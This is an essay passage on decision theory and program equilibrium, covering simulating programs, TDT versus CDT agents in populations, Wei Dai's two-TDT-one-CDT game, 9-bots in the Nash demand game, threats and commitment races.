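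A mediator who can also promise money can avoid this problem. Suppose the payoffs are money and the mediator cooperates for two or three signers unless an outsider defects. If the outsider defects, the mediator defects for the two signers and pays them 2 units each. Each signer then has 4, more than the 3 they could get by cooperating on their own, and the outsider has only 2. Everyone therefore signs, and the mediator never has to pay. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz prove that a mediator with both powers can do this at no cost throughout the same class of games.

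The promised payments compensate the signers for what they would lose by refusing a free rider. TDT agents get no such compensation, so they cooperate and let the defector gain.

### Simulating the other players

Programs can cooperate by simulating each other, even if their texts don't match. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a two-player program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated action.

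The nested simulations resemble the rounds of a repeated game played by tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. With orthonormal's payoffs, a DefectBot that meets one of these programs averages 2 + 3ε children. A cooperator gets 3, so defecting does worse as long as ε is below one third.

The program needs no proofs, so it can deal with an opponent whose code is too complicated to reason about, such as a large neural network. But it has trouble when there are two opponents to simulate. Each simulated program starts two more simulations, those start four, and so on. Let h be the probability that a program finishes. It finishes if it cooperates at once, or if both of its simulations finish, so

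h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

This equation has two solutions, 1 and ε/(1 − ε), and the second is correct when ε is below one half. With ε at 5%, three such programs have only a 1 in 19 chance of finishing, whereas two always finish. Raising ε above one half solves the problem, but the programs then cooperate blindly more than half the time.

In some games, one simulation is enough. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a three-player dilemma where each program picks one of the others at random, simulates it and copies its move. Since each simulation starts at most one more, the chain always ends. Suppose that one player always defects. Each of the other two simulates the defector half the time and the other copier half the time, unless it cooperates at once. If d is the probability that a copier defects, then

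d = (1 − ε) × (1/2 + d/2), which gives d = (1 − ε)/(1 + ε).

With ε at 5%, each copier defects about 90% of the time, and under orthonormal's payoffs the DefectBot averages 2.57 children instead of the 6 it would have had by cooperating. So the copiers refuse to cooperate with free riders almost as reliably as CliqueBots do, and they also cooperate with other versions of themselves. The same calculation applies to a player who defects only some of the time, because the copiers then defect proportionally less often. Under these payoffs, cooperation is an equilibrium when ε is at most one half. In the researchers' own version, where cooperators also benefit from their own contributions, the limit is one third.

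Copying relies on the right response to a defection being the same whoever started it, so it fails in the game where player 1 can take units from another player. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees it defect, player 2 may be the culprit, or it may be punishing player 3 for defecting in a nested simulation. Player 1 can't tell which one to punish, and punishing the wrong one rewards the culprit. The researchers prove that no way of choosing whom to simulate solves this problem for Oesterheld's original kind of program.

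### A shared source of random numbers

The fix is to give all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε. If ε is 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.03, the count is two, which puts every program at step two of an imaginary repeated game.

A program at step two simulates all the players at the earlier steps by deleting numbers from the front of the list. Deleting one number puts them at step one, and deleting two puts them at step zero, where they make their opening moves without simulating anyone. The simulations give the program a history of what each player did at each step, so it can punish whoever defected first. The simulated programs can't determine how many numbers are missing, so they can't distinguish the simulation from the real game.

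Every chain of simulations ends, because each level has fewer numbers left before the stopping point. The number of simulations grows exponentially with the number of levels, but most are duplicates, which a program can avoid rerunning by storing its results. With this method, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer recover a folk theorem for any number of players, covering outcomes that give each player strictly more than the others could limit it to.

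If each program has its own private list instead, the method still works in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move. Both orthonormal's game and the one in which player 1 punishes the others are of this kind. In the second, a player who defects with probability q gains 5q and loses 6q(1 − ε) through punishment, so defecting lowers that player's payoff when ε is below one sixth.

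It fails when punishment requires two players to act at the same time. In another of the paper's examples, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If they all cooperate, each gets 10. If any defect, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. If two pirates hire lawyers, all three get 9 whatever the third does, but a single lawyer can't stop a defector.

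Suppose pirate 1 defects three quarters of the time, and decides in a way that gives the same move at every step another program simulates. Each of the others then sees a defection at most three quarters of the time. Since their random numbers are independent, both hire lawyers on only 9/16 of occasions, and often when pirate 1 has in fact cooperated. In the other 7/16, pirate 1 averages 13 pieces, from 14 when it defects and 10 when it cooperates. Its overall average is

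9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10.75.

This is better than the 10 it gets by cooperating. If the others respond by defecting instead, it still averages about 10.66. With a shared list, the other two would see the defection and hire their lawyers together.

The paper proves that a program that learns about the others only by running them can't sustain full cooperation among the pirates without shared random numbers. The proof excludes programs that use tricks such as refusing to finish. Tennenholtz's programs can sustain full cooperation because they compare text, so all of them see the same mismatch. This exact matching is fragile, but it lets players coordinate a punishment in ways that simulation alone can't.

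More recent work has mostly studied two-player games. Levine describes simulation as a third approach alongside comparing texts and searching for proofs, and reports that its supporters consider it more robust than the proof-based approach. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studies programs that language models write for two-player games. Duclaux and colleagues also restrict their framework to two players, but they relax the assumption that programs can read each other perfectly. Each program has only probabilities for what its opponent might be. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation, both in equilibrium and in simulated evolution. More transparency needn't increase cooperation in the same way with three players, since TDT agents tolerate a free rider even when they can read its code perfectly.

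### From an equilibrium to a population

A programmer can use an equilibrium to choose what to submit when the other players have already submitted suitable programs. In Omega's population, however, an agent has to play with whichever agents it meets. For example, suppose programs that copy a randomly chosen player share a large population with one other type, with ε at 5% and orthonormal's three-player payoffs. The table shows how common the copiers must be at the start to take over.

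| The rest of the population | Starting share the copiers need |
|---|---|
| DefectBots | more than 16% |
| Ten equally common versions of CliqueBot | more than 18% |
| A single version of CliqueBot | more than 53% |
| CooperateBots | no share is enough, since everyone leaves 6 children |

Against DefectBots, copiers eventually do much better than TDT agents do, since TDT agents stop at half the population. But copiers need a starting share of 16% to spread among DefectBots, while TDT agents can spread from any starting share. When a copier meets two DefectBots, it cooperates by chance 5% of the time and so leaves 1.9 children on average instead of 2. This small loss matters while copiers are too rare to meet each other. Reducing the probability of chance cooperation, ε, from 5% to 1% lowers the starting share they need to about 7%.

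A lower ε hardly helps copiers against a single version of CliqueBot, because each type cooperates almost entirely with its own kind. If copiers make up 10% of that population, they average 1.98 children and the CliqueBots average 5.27. Three copiers who meet still cooperate, and none could gain by defecting, but a copier plays with two others in only one game in a hundred.

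## A causal agent hidden among timeless agents

In pairs, TDT agents drive out DefectBots as long as all players can read each other's code. If the TDT agents don't know whom they are playing, they can lose to DefectBots in pairs too. Wei Dai found an example in August 2009, two years before orthonormal posed the three-player paradox. Wei Dai's example later became known as 2TDT-1CDT, after its two TDT players and one CDT player.

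### Two TDT programs and one that you submit

Omega has written two programs that run TDT. One wants paperclips and the other wants staples, so neither cares what the other gets, and neither can change its own code. You write a third program, and Omega shows your program's code to the other two. Omega then picks two of the three at random to play a single prisoner's dilemma, without telling them whom they are playing.

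| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 5 each | 0 for you, 6 for the other |
| You defect | 6 for you, 0 for the other | 1 each |

Suppose you submit a CDT program, which will defect. If Omega picks a TDT program, its opponent is equally likely to be your program or the other TDT program, which will make the same move it does. Cooperating therefore gets it ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5 on average, while defecting gets it 1, because both possible opponents would then defect. So the TDT programs cooperate, and your program gets 6 if Omega picks it.

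Now suppose you submit a TDT program. All three programs reason alike, so each gets 5 if they all cooperate and 1 if they all defect. They cooperate, and your program gets 5. You do better by submitting the CDT program. Dai pointed out that this is true even if you are a TDT agent yourself. The other programs read what you submit, so your choice affects them causally, and you should submit the CDT program under either theory.

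Your program earns the extra unit because the TDT programs can't tell when they are playing it. Causal reasoning isn't necessary, since a DefectBot would also get 6. If the TDT programs could recognize your program, they would cooperate with each other and defect against it, and it would get 1. With only two programs in the game, each would know which program it was playing. Adding a third makes the opponent's identity uncertain, so a defector can go unrecognized even though only two programs ever play.

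Dai used the example to challenge Yudkowsky's claim that TDT is "reflectively consistent", meaning that a TDT agent wouldn't choose to replace its way of making decisions with a different one. Yudkowsky made this claim for problems where the payoff depends on your decision and not on the algorithm behind it. Dai asked readers to imagine playing the game themselves, with a chance to rewrite their own code first. Omega's programs can't rewrite theirs, so your decision to rewrite yours doesn't mean that they will do the same. Dai argued that if enough was at stake, a TDT agent would turn itself into something that defects.

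### From three programs to a population

The same calculation applies to a large population whose members meet in random pairs and can't recognise each other. Let r be the share of TDT agents. A TDT agent expects 5r if it and the other TDT agents cooperate, and 1 if they all defect, so it cooperates when r is more than one fifth. A CDT agent then expects 6r + 1 × (1 − r) = 1 + 5r, which is 1 more than a TDT agent expects.

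| Share of TDT agents | What TDT agents do | TDT average | CDT average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | cooperate | 4.95 | 5.95 |
| 50% | cooperate | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| 25% | cooperate | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 10% | defect | 1 | 1 |

Suppose each agent plays once per generation and leaves one child for every unit it earns. CDT agents that start at 1% of the population need about 22 generations to reach half. Four generations later, TDT agents are down to 14% and defect like everybody else, so the mix stops changing. The average payoff has fallen from nearly 5 to 1. If chance later lifts the TDT agents above 20%, they start cooperating again and lose what they gained. TDT agents can't take over a CDT population either, because while they are rare they defect and earn the same as CDT agents.

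Orthonormal's far-sighted agents don't solve this problem, because they relied on recognising free riders from their code. Agents who can't do that would have to refuse to cooperate with anyone, and would then leave 1 child each. As long as they are more than a fifth of the population, they leave more than 1 child each by cooperating. So even a far-sighted agent would cooperate, and its descendants would grow in number while their share of the population fell. Agents that wanted to protect their share would all defect, and could stay at 99% of the population indefinitely with 1 unit each.

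This contradicts a claim in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020), which simulates pairs of agents that receive an imperfect signal of each other's type. Topper concludes that FDT can do better than CDT in such a population but never worse, because an FDT agent cooperates only when that has a higher expected payoff than defecting. In that version of the dilemma, each agent gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. Suppose there is no signal and 90% of the agents follow FDT. Each FDT agent expects 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 1 = 6.4 if they all cooperate and 4 if they all defect, so they cooperate. The CDT agents defect and expect 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. Cooperating is the better choice for the FDT agents, but they still do worse than the CDT agents. FDT did well in the simulations when the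 signal was good enough for FDT agents to find each other.

### Ninety-nine agents against one

Arbital's *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample* (2016) describes a larger version, in which 99 LDT agents and one CDT agent play a tournament of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. If each agent plays every other once with Dai's payoffs, the CDT agent defects against 99 cooperators and gets 99 × 6 = 594. Each LDT agent gets 98 × 5 = 490 from the other LDT agents and nothing from the CDT agent.

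Comparing 594 with 490 is slightly off, because the CDT agent has 99 LDT opponents and each LDT agent has only 98. A better comparison is between the scores different agents would get in the same seat.

| The hundredth agent | Its total | Total for each of the other 99 |
|---|---|---|
| CDT agent | 594 | 490 |
| LDT agent | 495 | 495 |
| CDT agent, if the LDT agents defect too | 99 | 99 |

The CDT agent still finishes 99 ahead of an LDT agent in its seat, or 1 per game.

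A reader replied that the LDT agents hadn't lost anything. They do well by cooperating, and the reader calculated that a CDT agent in the same position would do far worse because everyone would defect. That is correct if *every* LDT agent becomes a CDT agent, since each would then get 99. But a single CDT agent that replaced an LDT agent would do better than the agent it replaced. It would face 98 LDT agents and the original CDT agent, and would get 98 × 6 + 1 = 589 instead of 490.

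The reader also suggested that a fairer test would keep all the other players fixed, leave one seat blank, and compare the agents that might fill it. But CDT wins this test in the reader's example, where the other players are one CDT agent and 100 LDT agents. A CDT agent in the blank seat gets 601, while an LDT agent gets 500.

So the answer depends on how many agents switch. A single agent that switches from LDT to CDT gains 1 per game. If all the agents switch, each goes from 5 per game to 1.

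### Whether everyone plays the same game

Yudkowsky's first response to Dai, in 2009, was that the example fell outside the class of problems he had designed the original TDT for, in which Omega's behaviour depends directly on what you do. In Dai's game, the other programs respond to how your decision depends on theirs, so different algorithms face different payoffs. A TDT program has to choose between 5 and 1, because the others defect if it does, while a CDT program chooses between 5 and 6, because the others cooperate whatever it does.

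The article on Arbital makes the same point with a more extreme case. A CDT agent and an LDT agent each find a $20 bill in the street. Two days earlier, Omega bombed an orphanage if the LDT algorithm's output in this situation is to pick up the money. The LDT agent leaves the bill. The CDT agent considers the test fair, because Omega has already gone, nobody can affect the orphanage now, and anyone could have had the $20. The LDT agent considers it grossly unfair, because the bombing depended on its choice and not on the CDT agent's. It would make a similar complaint about the tournament, where 98 opponents mirror its moves but not its rival's.

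Omega, however, singled out the LDT algorithm when it decided whether to bomb the orphanage, whereas nobody singled out LDT agents in the tournament. Their moves are linked simply because there are many of them, as their supporters would like.

Yudkowsky accepted part of this, writing that the tournament does seem, in some sense, like a natural or realistic case where a CDT agent could do better. He also conceded that even the orphanage case, taken at face value, seems enough to "technically refute" the general claim that LDT agents end up rich on a strictly larger class of fair problems than CDT agents do. On that claim, nobody would lose anything by switching to LDT. Once each theory has its own idea of which problems are fair, neither theory's class contains the other's. A supporter of LDT then has to argue that LDT is right about which problems are fair, or that the problems it handles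 well are more common or more important.

### Threatening to defect

Yudkowsky also suggested that the TDT programs might not cooperate. Suppose they defect whenever you submit a CDT program. Your program then gets 1, whereas a TDT program would have got 5, so the threat leads you to submit a TDT program if you know about it beforehand. If you submit a CDT program anyway and they carry out the threat, each TDT program gets 1 instead of an average of 2.5.

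Dai agreed this was a good point. The game would have at least two equilibria, and you would submit a CDT program in only one of them. He asked whether there was a way to choose between them, and tried to rule out the threat by changing the game. In his new version, Omega creates the TDT programs after you submit yours and builds your program's code into their beliefs as a given. They know nothing about you.

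Yudkowsky answered that the TDT agents might infer that you exist. He compared the CDT program to a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it. TDT agents may sensibly keep cooperating if the chance that they are playing the cardboard is small enough, and getting 6 doesn't make the cardboard smarter than they are. But somebody wrote the "D", and if they did so because they expected TDT agents to cooperate, the agents have a reason to respond to that person's plan instead of treating the cardboard as a fixed part of the environment.

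Yudkowsky also rejected the idea that a TDT agent would have to rewrite itself to take advantage of the others. He argued that any reason to become a CDT agent should also be a reason to defect without changing its code. Dai replied that the change would serve as a disguise. Omega's programs can see their opponent's code, so they could punish an agent that still ran TDT and planned to defect, but they couldn't distinguish an agent that had rewritten itself from one that had always been a CDT agent. If everyone knew that Omega mostly invited agents that had always been CDT agents, a threat to punish rewritten ones wouldn't be very credible, because the programs would mostly be punishing agents that had never chosen to rewrite themselves.

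Another commenter thought the disguise could stop working if many agents rewrote themselves as CDT agents, because anyone who met a CDT agent would suspect a plot. Even the genuine CDT agents would then lose their advantage.

#### Alice and Bob

These arguments about threats assume that somebody chose the CDT program and could have chosen differently. The LessWrong user cousin_it asked what would happen if nobody had chosen it. In the thought experiment, two parallel universes each have a large population of TDT agents, and a child who looks like everybody else is born in each. Alice, born in one universe, is a TDT agent, while Bob, born in the other, uses CDT because of a random mutation. Both play many prisoner's dilemmas with their neighbours, who don't know whom they are playing. After 100 games with cooperating neighbours, Bob has 600 units and Alice has 500. "It looks like Bob's life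 will be much happier than Alice's, right?" cousin_it wrote, and asked what force would keep the number of Bobs small.

A threat to defect can't prevent a mutation. Bob's neighbours also can't punish him alone, because they don't know who he is. They would have to defect against everyone, and each of them would lose nearly 4 units per game.

Yudkowsky had suggested, while stressing that he was highly unsure, that TDT agents might set a minimum frequency of cooperators and all start defecting if any noticeable group defected. Suppose the TDT agents in the population described earlier stop cooperating once CDT agents reach 5%, which takes nine generations. The mix then stays at about 95% TDT agents, and everyone gets 1 unit from then on. The rule keeps CDT agents rare but leaves everyone else much worse off. It would be worth having mainly if potential defectors could foresee it and decide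 to cooperate.

### The value of being uncorrelated

Arbital's other reply is that CDT deserves no credit for the CDT agent's score. A hypothetical agent called LDT-Prime runs a slightly different version of LDT and doesn't see its choice as tied to the other agents' choices. In the tournament it defects and gets 594, just like the CDT agent. It also takes one box in Newcomb's problem, where the CDT agent takes two, so if you could choose which agent to be, you would choose LDT-Prime.

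This is a good argument that the advantage comes from being independent of the majority. How large the advantage is, and who can have it, follows from the payoffs. In Dai's game, cooperating costs you 1 unit and gives your opponent 5. Suppose that a group makes up a share s of the population and its members always make the same move. If they switch from defecting to cooperating, each loses 1 per game but gains 5 whenever it meets another member. The average gain is

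5s − 1,

which is positive when s is more than one fifth. It doesn't matter what the other groups do.

| Groups whose members move together | What they do | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| One group of 100% | cooperates | 5 |
| 99% and 1% | the large group cooperates, the small one defects | 4.95 and 5.95 |
| 60% and 40% | both cooperate | 5 each |
| Six equal groups | all defect | 1 each |

A small group does well only if most of the other players belong to a large one. With six equal groups, each has an incentive to defect, and they all get a fifth of what they could have had as a single group. Yudkowsky noted this problem in 2009, writing that if every small group reasons that it can get away with defecting, then all the small groups are reasoning alike and really form one large group.

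He added that you can't leave a large group on purpose. If you decide to base your move on random noise to break your link to the others, they have the same reason to do so, and your decision is still linked to theirs. He suggested that independence may be a "nonrenewable resource", which an agent might be able to preserve but couldn't create. The designers of an AI, for example, should at least avoid linking its decisions needlessly to those of other systems. But he also said that much of this wasn't something he would try in real life.

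The LDT-Prime argument requires that a slight change in the algorithm be enough to break the link between agents' choices. But if it is, LDT agents written by different people would mostly be independent of each other, and they would all defect. Supporters of LDT hope instead that agents with quite different code would still recognise their choices as linked, as long as they all used something close to LDT. In that case, LDT-Prime can't be just a slight variant, because a slight variant's choices would still be linked to those of the other agents.

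If an independent LDT-Prime existed, it could match a CDT agent's success as a rare mutant without ruining the population once it became common. Starting at 1% of the population, LDT-Primes would grow as fast as CDT agents at first and pass a fifth after 17 generations. They would then meet each other often enough to do better by cooperating. Everyone would get 5, and the mix would stop changing, whereas CDT agents would keep defecting until everyone got only 1. LDT-Prime wouldn't protect the population from CDT agents, however, because a CDT mutant would still get 1 more per game than anyone else.

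#### A single opponent that copies one theory

In a later discussion on LessWrong, a commenter reduced the problem to a game with one opponent, a program that makes whatever move a UDT agent would make against it. A UDT agent knows the program will match its move, so it cooperates and gets 5 instead of 1. The program therefore cooperates with everyone, and a CDT agent defects against it and gets 6.

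| The opponent makes the move of | UDT agent gets | CDT agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| a UDT agent | 5 | 6 |
| a CDT agent | 1 | 1 |
| whichever agent is playing it | 5 | 1 |

If both agents face the same fixed program, the CDT agent never does worse than the UDT agent. If each faces a program that copies its own move, as in Newcomb's problem, the UDT agent does much better. The two sides agreed on all the numbers but disagreed about which rows to compare.

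Another commenter objected that a program can guarantee the same move as a UDT agent only if it contains that agent's entire mind, including its current knowledge, which seems hard to distinguish from mind-reading. A UDT agent that knew even slightly more than its copy could perhaps use the difference to defect safely. The first commenter replied that the same reasoning would stop two otherwise identical agents from cooperating if one were painted red and the other blue, because each could use its colour as an excuse to defect.

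### Wei Dai's question in 2023

Dai raised the problem again in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), using a population of mostly TDT or UDT agents and a few CDT agents whom nobody can identify. He wrote that the CDT agents do better and asked, "What does this imply?" The problem was one of seven he listed, and he knew of no definitive solution to any of them. He suggested that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute might have interested more academic philosophers if it had presented this line of thought as a source of new puzzles, not as a clear advance. He was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track.

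Several commenters on the post didn't think the example counted against UDT. One said it was just a special case of a familiar point, that it is always useful if other people think your choices are linked to theirs and you know they aren't, just as it is useful to know you can cheat without being caught. Dai didn't accept that anybody was being fooled, because everyone in the population knows how many CDT agents it includes. A major argument for UDT is that a CDT agent would always want to become more like a UDT agent. Dai found the example puzzling because it takes that argument away, since a CDT agent in this population would want to stay as it is.

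#### Red rooms and blue rooms

Another commenter imagined a population of only UDT agents, with 99% in blue rooms and 1% in red rooms. Those in red rooms might reason that they are an easily identified minority and can safely defect against the rest. If so, the CDT agents in Dai's example do no better than UDT agents with a special label.

The commenter then noticed a complication. A UDT agent that learns its room colour only later would still choose one rule to cover both colours. If everyone always cooperates, the average payoff is 5. If agents in blue rooms cooperate and agents in red rooms defect, the average is 0.99 × 4.95 + 0.01 × 5.95 = 4.96. The agent prefers 5, so it would cooperate even in a red room. It would defect only if it knew its colour from the beginning. The commenter also wondered what would happen if each agent had its own serial number instead. If every number could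 serve as a reason to defect, the population would break up into groups of one, and everybody would get 1.

The discussion also noted that CDT agents defect even when they are the majority, so they never give a minority of UDT agents any advantage. Labelled UDT agents would cooperate once they became the majority, and a new minority could then exploit them. CDT is therefore more stable under natural selection, even though a population of CDT agents gets much lower payoffs.

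#### Caring about a group

One reader thought the puzzle was really about group size. If two groups enter a tournament and each chooses the strategy best for its own members on average, the smaller group can score higher. Members of the larger group would then be at a disadvantage, whatever their decision theory, because they care about more people.

Dai replied that the situation isn't symmetrical, because one TDT agent among two CDT agents doesn't do better than they do, even though it is in the minority. TDT agents also don't care about each other. One would attack another and take its resources if it could do so without bad consequences for itself. The reader admitted having trouble formally distinguishing agents who care about each other from agents who are clever enough to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma with Dai's payoffs, there may be no difference between the two, because a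 group of selfish agents whose choices are linked cooperates whenever 5s − 1 is positive, and so does a group that cares only about its own average score.

#### Whether a CDT agent can know what it is

One commenter also doubted that the CDT agent could be confident of its advantage, since it would have to be confident that it wasn't linked to the UDT agents around it. Even if a testable mutation caused agents to use CDT, an agent might have some doubt about the test. It would have to avoid any line of thought that might convince it that it was a UDT agent. A UDT agent wouldn't have to worry about this, so it would be freer to examine its own mind.

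Somebody replied that a CDT agent doesn't need to know that it is one. It works out the causal effects of each move and picks the better move, just as a person who prefers tea to coffee can choose tea without estimating the probability that they prefer it. This seems right for the game itself, since a CDT agent defects whatever it believes about its opponent.

The objection has more force for people, as the original commenter pointed out. People often don't know which decision theory they follow or should follow, and they think and argue about it before they act. An example that rules out such doubts may not apply to us. Dai thought the CDT agent should be very careful not to become a TDT agent, hand its decisions to a TDT AI, or accidentally become linked to the agents around it, and he asked how we could know that we aren't in its position.

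With his payoffs, the answer depends on how many others would follow the same reasoning. If you defect and nobody else's choice is linked to yours, you gain 1 per game. If half the population reasons the same way and also defects, each of you loses 1.5.

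## Bargaining with simple agents that never give way

The CDT agent in Dai's game did well because nobody could tell it apart from the others. An agent can also do well because the other players can see that it is too simple to bargain with. The LessWrong writer Zack M. Davis tells a story about such agents in *Funk-tunul's Legacy; Or, The Legend of the Extortion War* (2019), adapted from an idea of Jessica Taylor's.

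In the Nash demand game, two agents each name a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each agent gets the number it named. Otherwise both get nothing. The agents meet in random pairs, know what kind of agent they are facing, and leave offspring in proportion to what they earn.

### How the 9-bots spread

At first everyone is a CDT agent, and two CDT agents always name 5. (CDT doesn't require this. If you expect the other agent to name 6, your best reply is 4, so any two numbers that add up to 10 form an equilibrium.) Then some 9-bots arrive, programs that always name 9. A CDT agent can't change what a 9-bot will name, so it names 1 and gets 1, because it would get nothing if it named anything higher.

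| | Other is a CDT agent | Other is a 9-bot |
|---|---|---|
| You are a CDT agent | 5 each | 1 for you, 9 for the other |
| You are a 9-bot | 9 for you, 1 for the other | 0 each |

If a fraction p of the population are CDT agents and the rest are 9-bots, the CDT agents average 5p + 1(1 − p) = 4p + 1 and the 9-bots average 9p. The 9-bots earn more as long as p is above one fifth. If 9-bots start at 1% of the population, they pass half in nine generations and then level off at 80%. At that point everyone averages 1.8, compared with 5 in a population of only CDT agents.

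The 9-bots succeed only because other agents recognise them. A CDT agent that didn't know whom it was facing would expect 5p from naming 5 and 1 from naming 1, so it would name 5 as long as p was above one fifth, and the 9-bots would earn nothing. *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (Poulsen, 2003) finds something similar in the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Selection eliminates tough players as long as proposers can't directly observe a responder's commitment to reject low offers.

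### Funk-tunul and her descendants

One CDT agent, Funk-tunul, decides to copy the 9-bots. She tells each CDT agent she meets that she will name 9, so the other agent names 1. When she meets a 9-bot, she names 1. If 9-bots make up 80% of the population, she averages 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, while everyone else averages 1.8. She would also have averaged 1.8 if she had refused to give in to the 9-bots.

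Funk-tunul's descendants treat CDT agents as she did and name 5 with each other. They must also decide what to do about the 9-bots. Let c, f and b be the shares of CDT agents, Funk-tunul's descendants and 9-bots.

| When they meet a 9-bot, the descendants | Descendants average | 9-bots average |
|---|---|---|
| name 1 | 9c + 5f + b | 9c + 9f |
| refuse | 9c + 5f | 9c |

The descendants always earn b more by giving in than by refusing. But if they always give in, they drive out the CDT agents and then get stuck where the CDT agents had been, at one fifth of the population, with 9-bots making up the rest and everyone averaging 1.8 again. If they refuse, they earn more than the 9-bots at every population mix.

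In the story, the descendants defy the 9-bots after finding a way to meet each other more often. Davis admitted that he hand-waved this step because his assumptions weren't giving him the ending he wanted. A commenter showed that he didn't need it. If the descendants want to grow as fast as possible relative to the 9-bots, they should give in while they are rare and refuse once they are common enough. With the other two types in their original proportions, they should switch at about 7% of the population. Descendants who start at 1% and follow this rule pass half the population in 13 generations and 99% in 16.

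The commenter also thought that CDT agents with the same goal would behave the same way. This seems right if each agent cares about the share of its whole type. When an agent refuses, its own type loses 1 unit and the 9-bots lose 9, so refusing is worthwhile even without logical dependence. Another reader objected that Funk-tunul wins by announcing her number first, which any clever CDT agent could do. So the story better illustrates how commitment works than how one decision theory beats another.

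### When refusal pays

A simpler way to resist is to name 5 every time. In a population of only 5-bots and 9-bots, the 9-bots never earn anything and disappear after one generation. It gets harder when CDT agents are around. If c is again the share of CDT agents and b the share of 9-bots, the averages are:

- CDT agent: 5 − 4b
- 5-bot: 5 − 5b
- 9-bot: 9c

A 5-bot gets 1 unit less than a CDT agent would each time it meets a 9-bot. But its refusal to give way helps 5-bots as a group, because 9-bots can then gain only from CDT agents. When 9-bots are rare, they average about 9c, where c is the CDT agents' share of the population, and everyone else averages about 5. The 9-bots therefore spread only if c is more than five ninths.

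A greedier program that always names 10 can invade when more than half of the agents use CDT. This explains a result in *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen, 1997), which compares "obstinate" agents, who make the same demand of everybody, with agents who adapt to their opponent. Evolution favours obstinate agents who insist on at least half of the total, and the only stable populations are those in which more than half of the agents always demand exactly half of the total.

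But those populations may not last. Whenever a few 9-bots appear, the CDT agents give in and collect 1, so they earn slightly more than the 5-bots. Each failed invasion therefore makes the next one a little easier. Dawid and Dermietzel (2004), in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*, simulated 100 agents over 50,000 periods, with a 1% chance of a random change whenever an agent updated its strategy. When every agent was obstinate, the population quickly settled on equal splits. When agents could also adapt to their opponents, equal splitting kept breaking down.

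The CDT agents are free riders here, since the 5-bots give up payoff to keep the 9-bots away. The 9-bots are not free riders, because a 9-bot, unlike a DefectBot in the three-player game, gets nothing from a bargain between two other agents. It earns something only if its own opponent gives way, so an agent can refuse it without spoiling a bargain with anyone else. A population of only 9-bots also earns nothing, whereas a population of only DefectBots can survive.

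### Stupid winners

Dai and Yudkowsky argued about this kind of advantage in 2009, in the same discussion as Dai's game with two TDT programs. They used the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each can dare (drive straight on) or swerve. These payoffs come from *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026).

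| | Other dares | Other swerves |
|---|---|---|
| You dare | −9 each | 5 for you, 1 for the other |
| You swerve | 1 for you, 5 for the other | 3 each |

If you see the other driver throw their steering wheel out of the window, you can only choose between crashing for −9 and swerving for 1, so you swerve. A 9-bot is in effect like that driver, except that it never had the option to give way.

Dai suggested that the order in which two programs "move" depends on which can simulate the other, not on which acts earlier. Suppose A can simulate B, but B is too simple to simulate A. A then takes B's move as given and responds to it, so B moves first in logical order and wins at chicken. Dai called such agents "stupid winners" and asked why TDT should lead to them.

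Yudkowsky replied that nobody had convinced him it did. He thought more computing power, knowledge or self-control should never harm a rational agent, because the agent can always use less of it. Dai answered that a TDT agent may not have that option. If it decides to think less, similar opponents may decide the same, and an opponent that can't simulate it may not believe it. An agent known to lack computing power has neither problem.

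Moving second can be an advantage. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who can predict your move beats you every time. Dai imagined choosing his move with a calculation on the digits of pi that only he had enough computing power to finish. His opponent couldn't predict the move, so the extra power would help Dai. In chicken, extra power is harmful because the stronger player uses it to find the best reply to a threat.

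Yudkowsky's main answer was that responding to threats gives others a reason to make them, so you should ignore most threats and respond only to offers you want people to make. If someone commits to destroying everything unless you pay a ransom, you refuse, even if they have also committed to ignoring your refusal. If they offer to trade silver for gold on terms that suit you both, you accept.

The philosopher Derek Parfit worked through a similar case in 1984. You share an island with someone who forces you to work by threatening to blow it up, and who always carries out threats. Parfit thought it would be rational to turn yourself into someone who ignores threats, provided the other person could see the change, because they would then stop threatening you. But if they forget and threaten you anyway, you ignore the threat and you both die. Parfit concluded that acquiring the disposition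 was rational but acting on it was not. Yudkowsky rejects this separation, as he does in Newcomb's problem.

His policy works on opponents who would have behaved differently if they had foreseen it. A 9-bot foresees nothing, so you lose 1 by refusing it, and its demand doesn't change. Refusal can still deter whoever writes 9-bots, or reduce the number of 9-bots your descendants meet.

Stupidity is also not generally an advantage. *Evolution of Smart-n Players* (Stahl 1991) models "dumb" players, who always make the same move, alongside players who reason about others to various depths. In games where reasoning leads to a single move, dumb players who happen to make that move survive alongside the smart ones ("being right is just as good as being smart"), while the other dumb players die out.

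### Commitment races

If moving first is an advantage, everyone wants to do it. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo warned in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that this can lead agents to rush into commitments. He uses "consequentialist" narrowly, for agents that look only at the expected consequences of their actions and ignore whether someone bullied them into their situation. Such agents are "bullies", because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and "cowards", because they give in to credible threats themselves. Each therefore gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to. But an agent that commits early has had little time to think, and two agents that commit in ignorance of each other may both have made themselves unable to give way.

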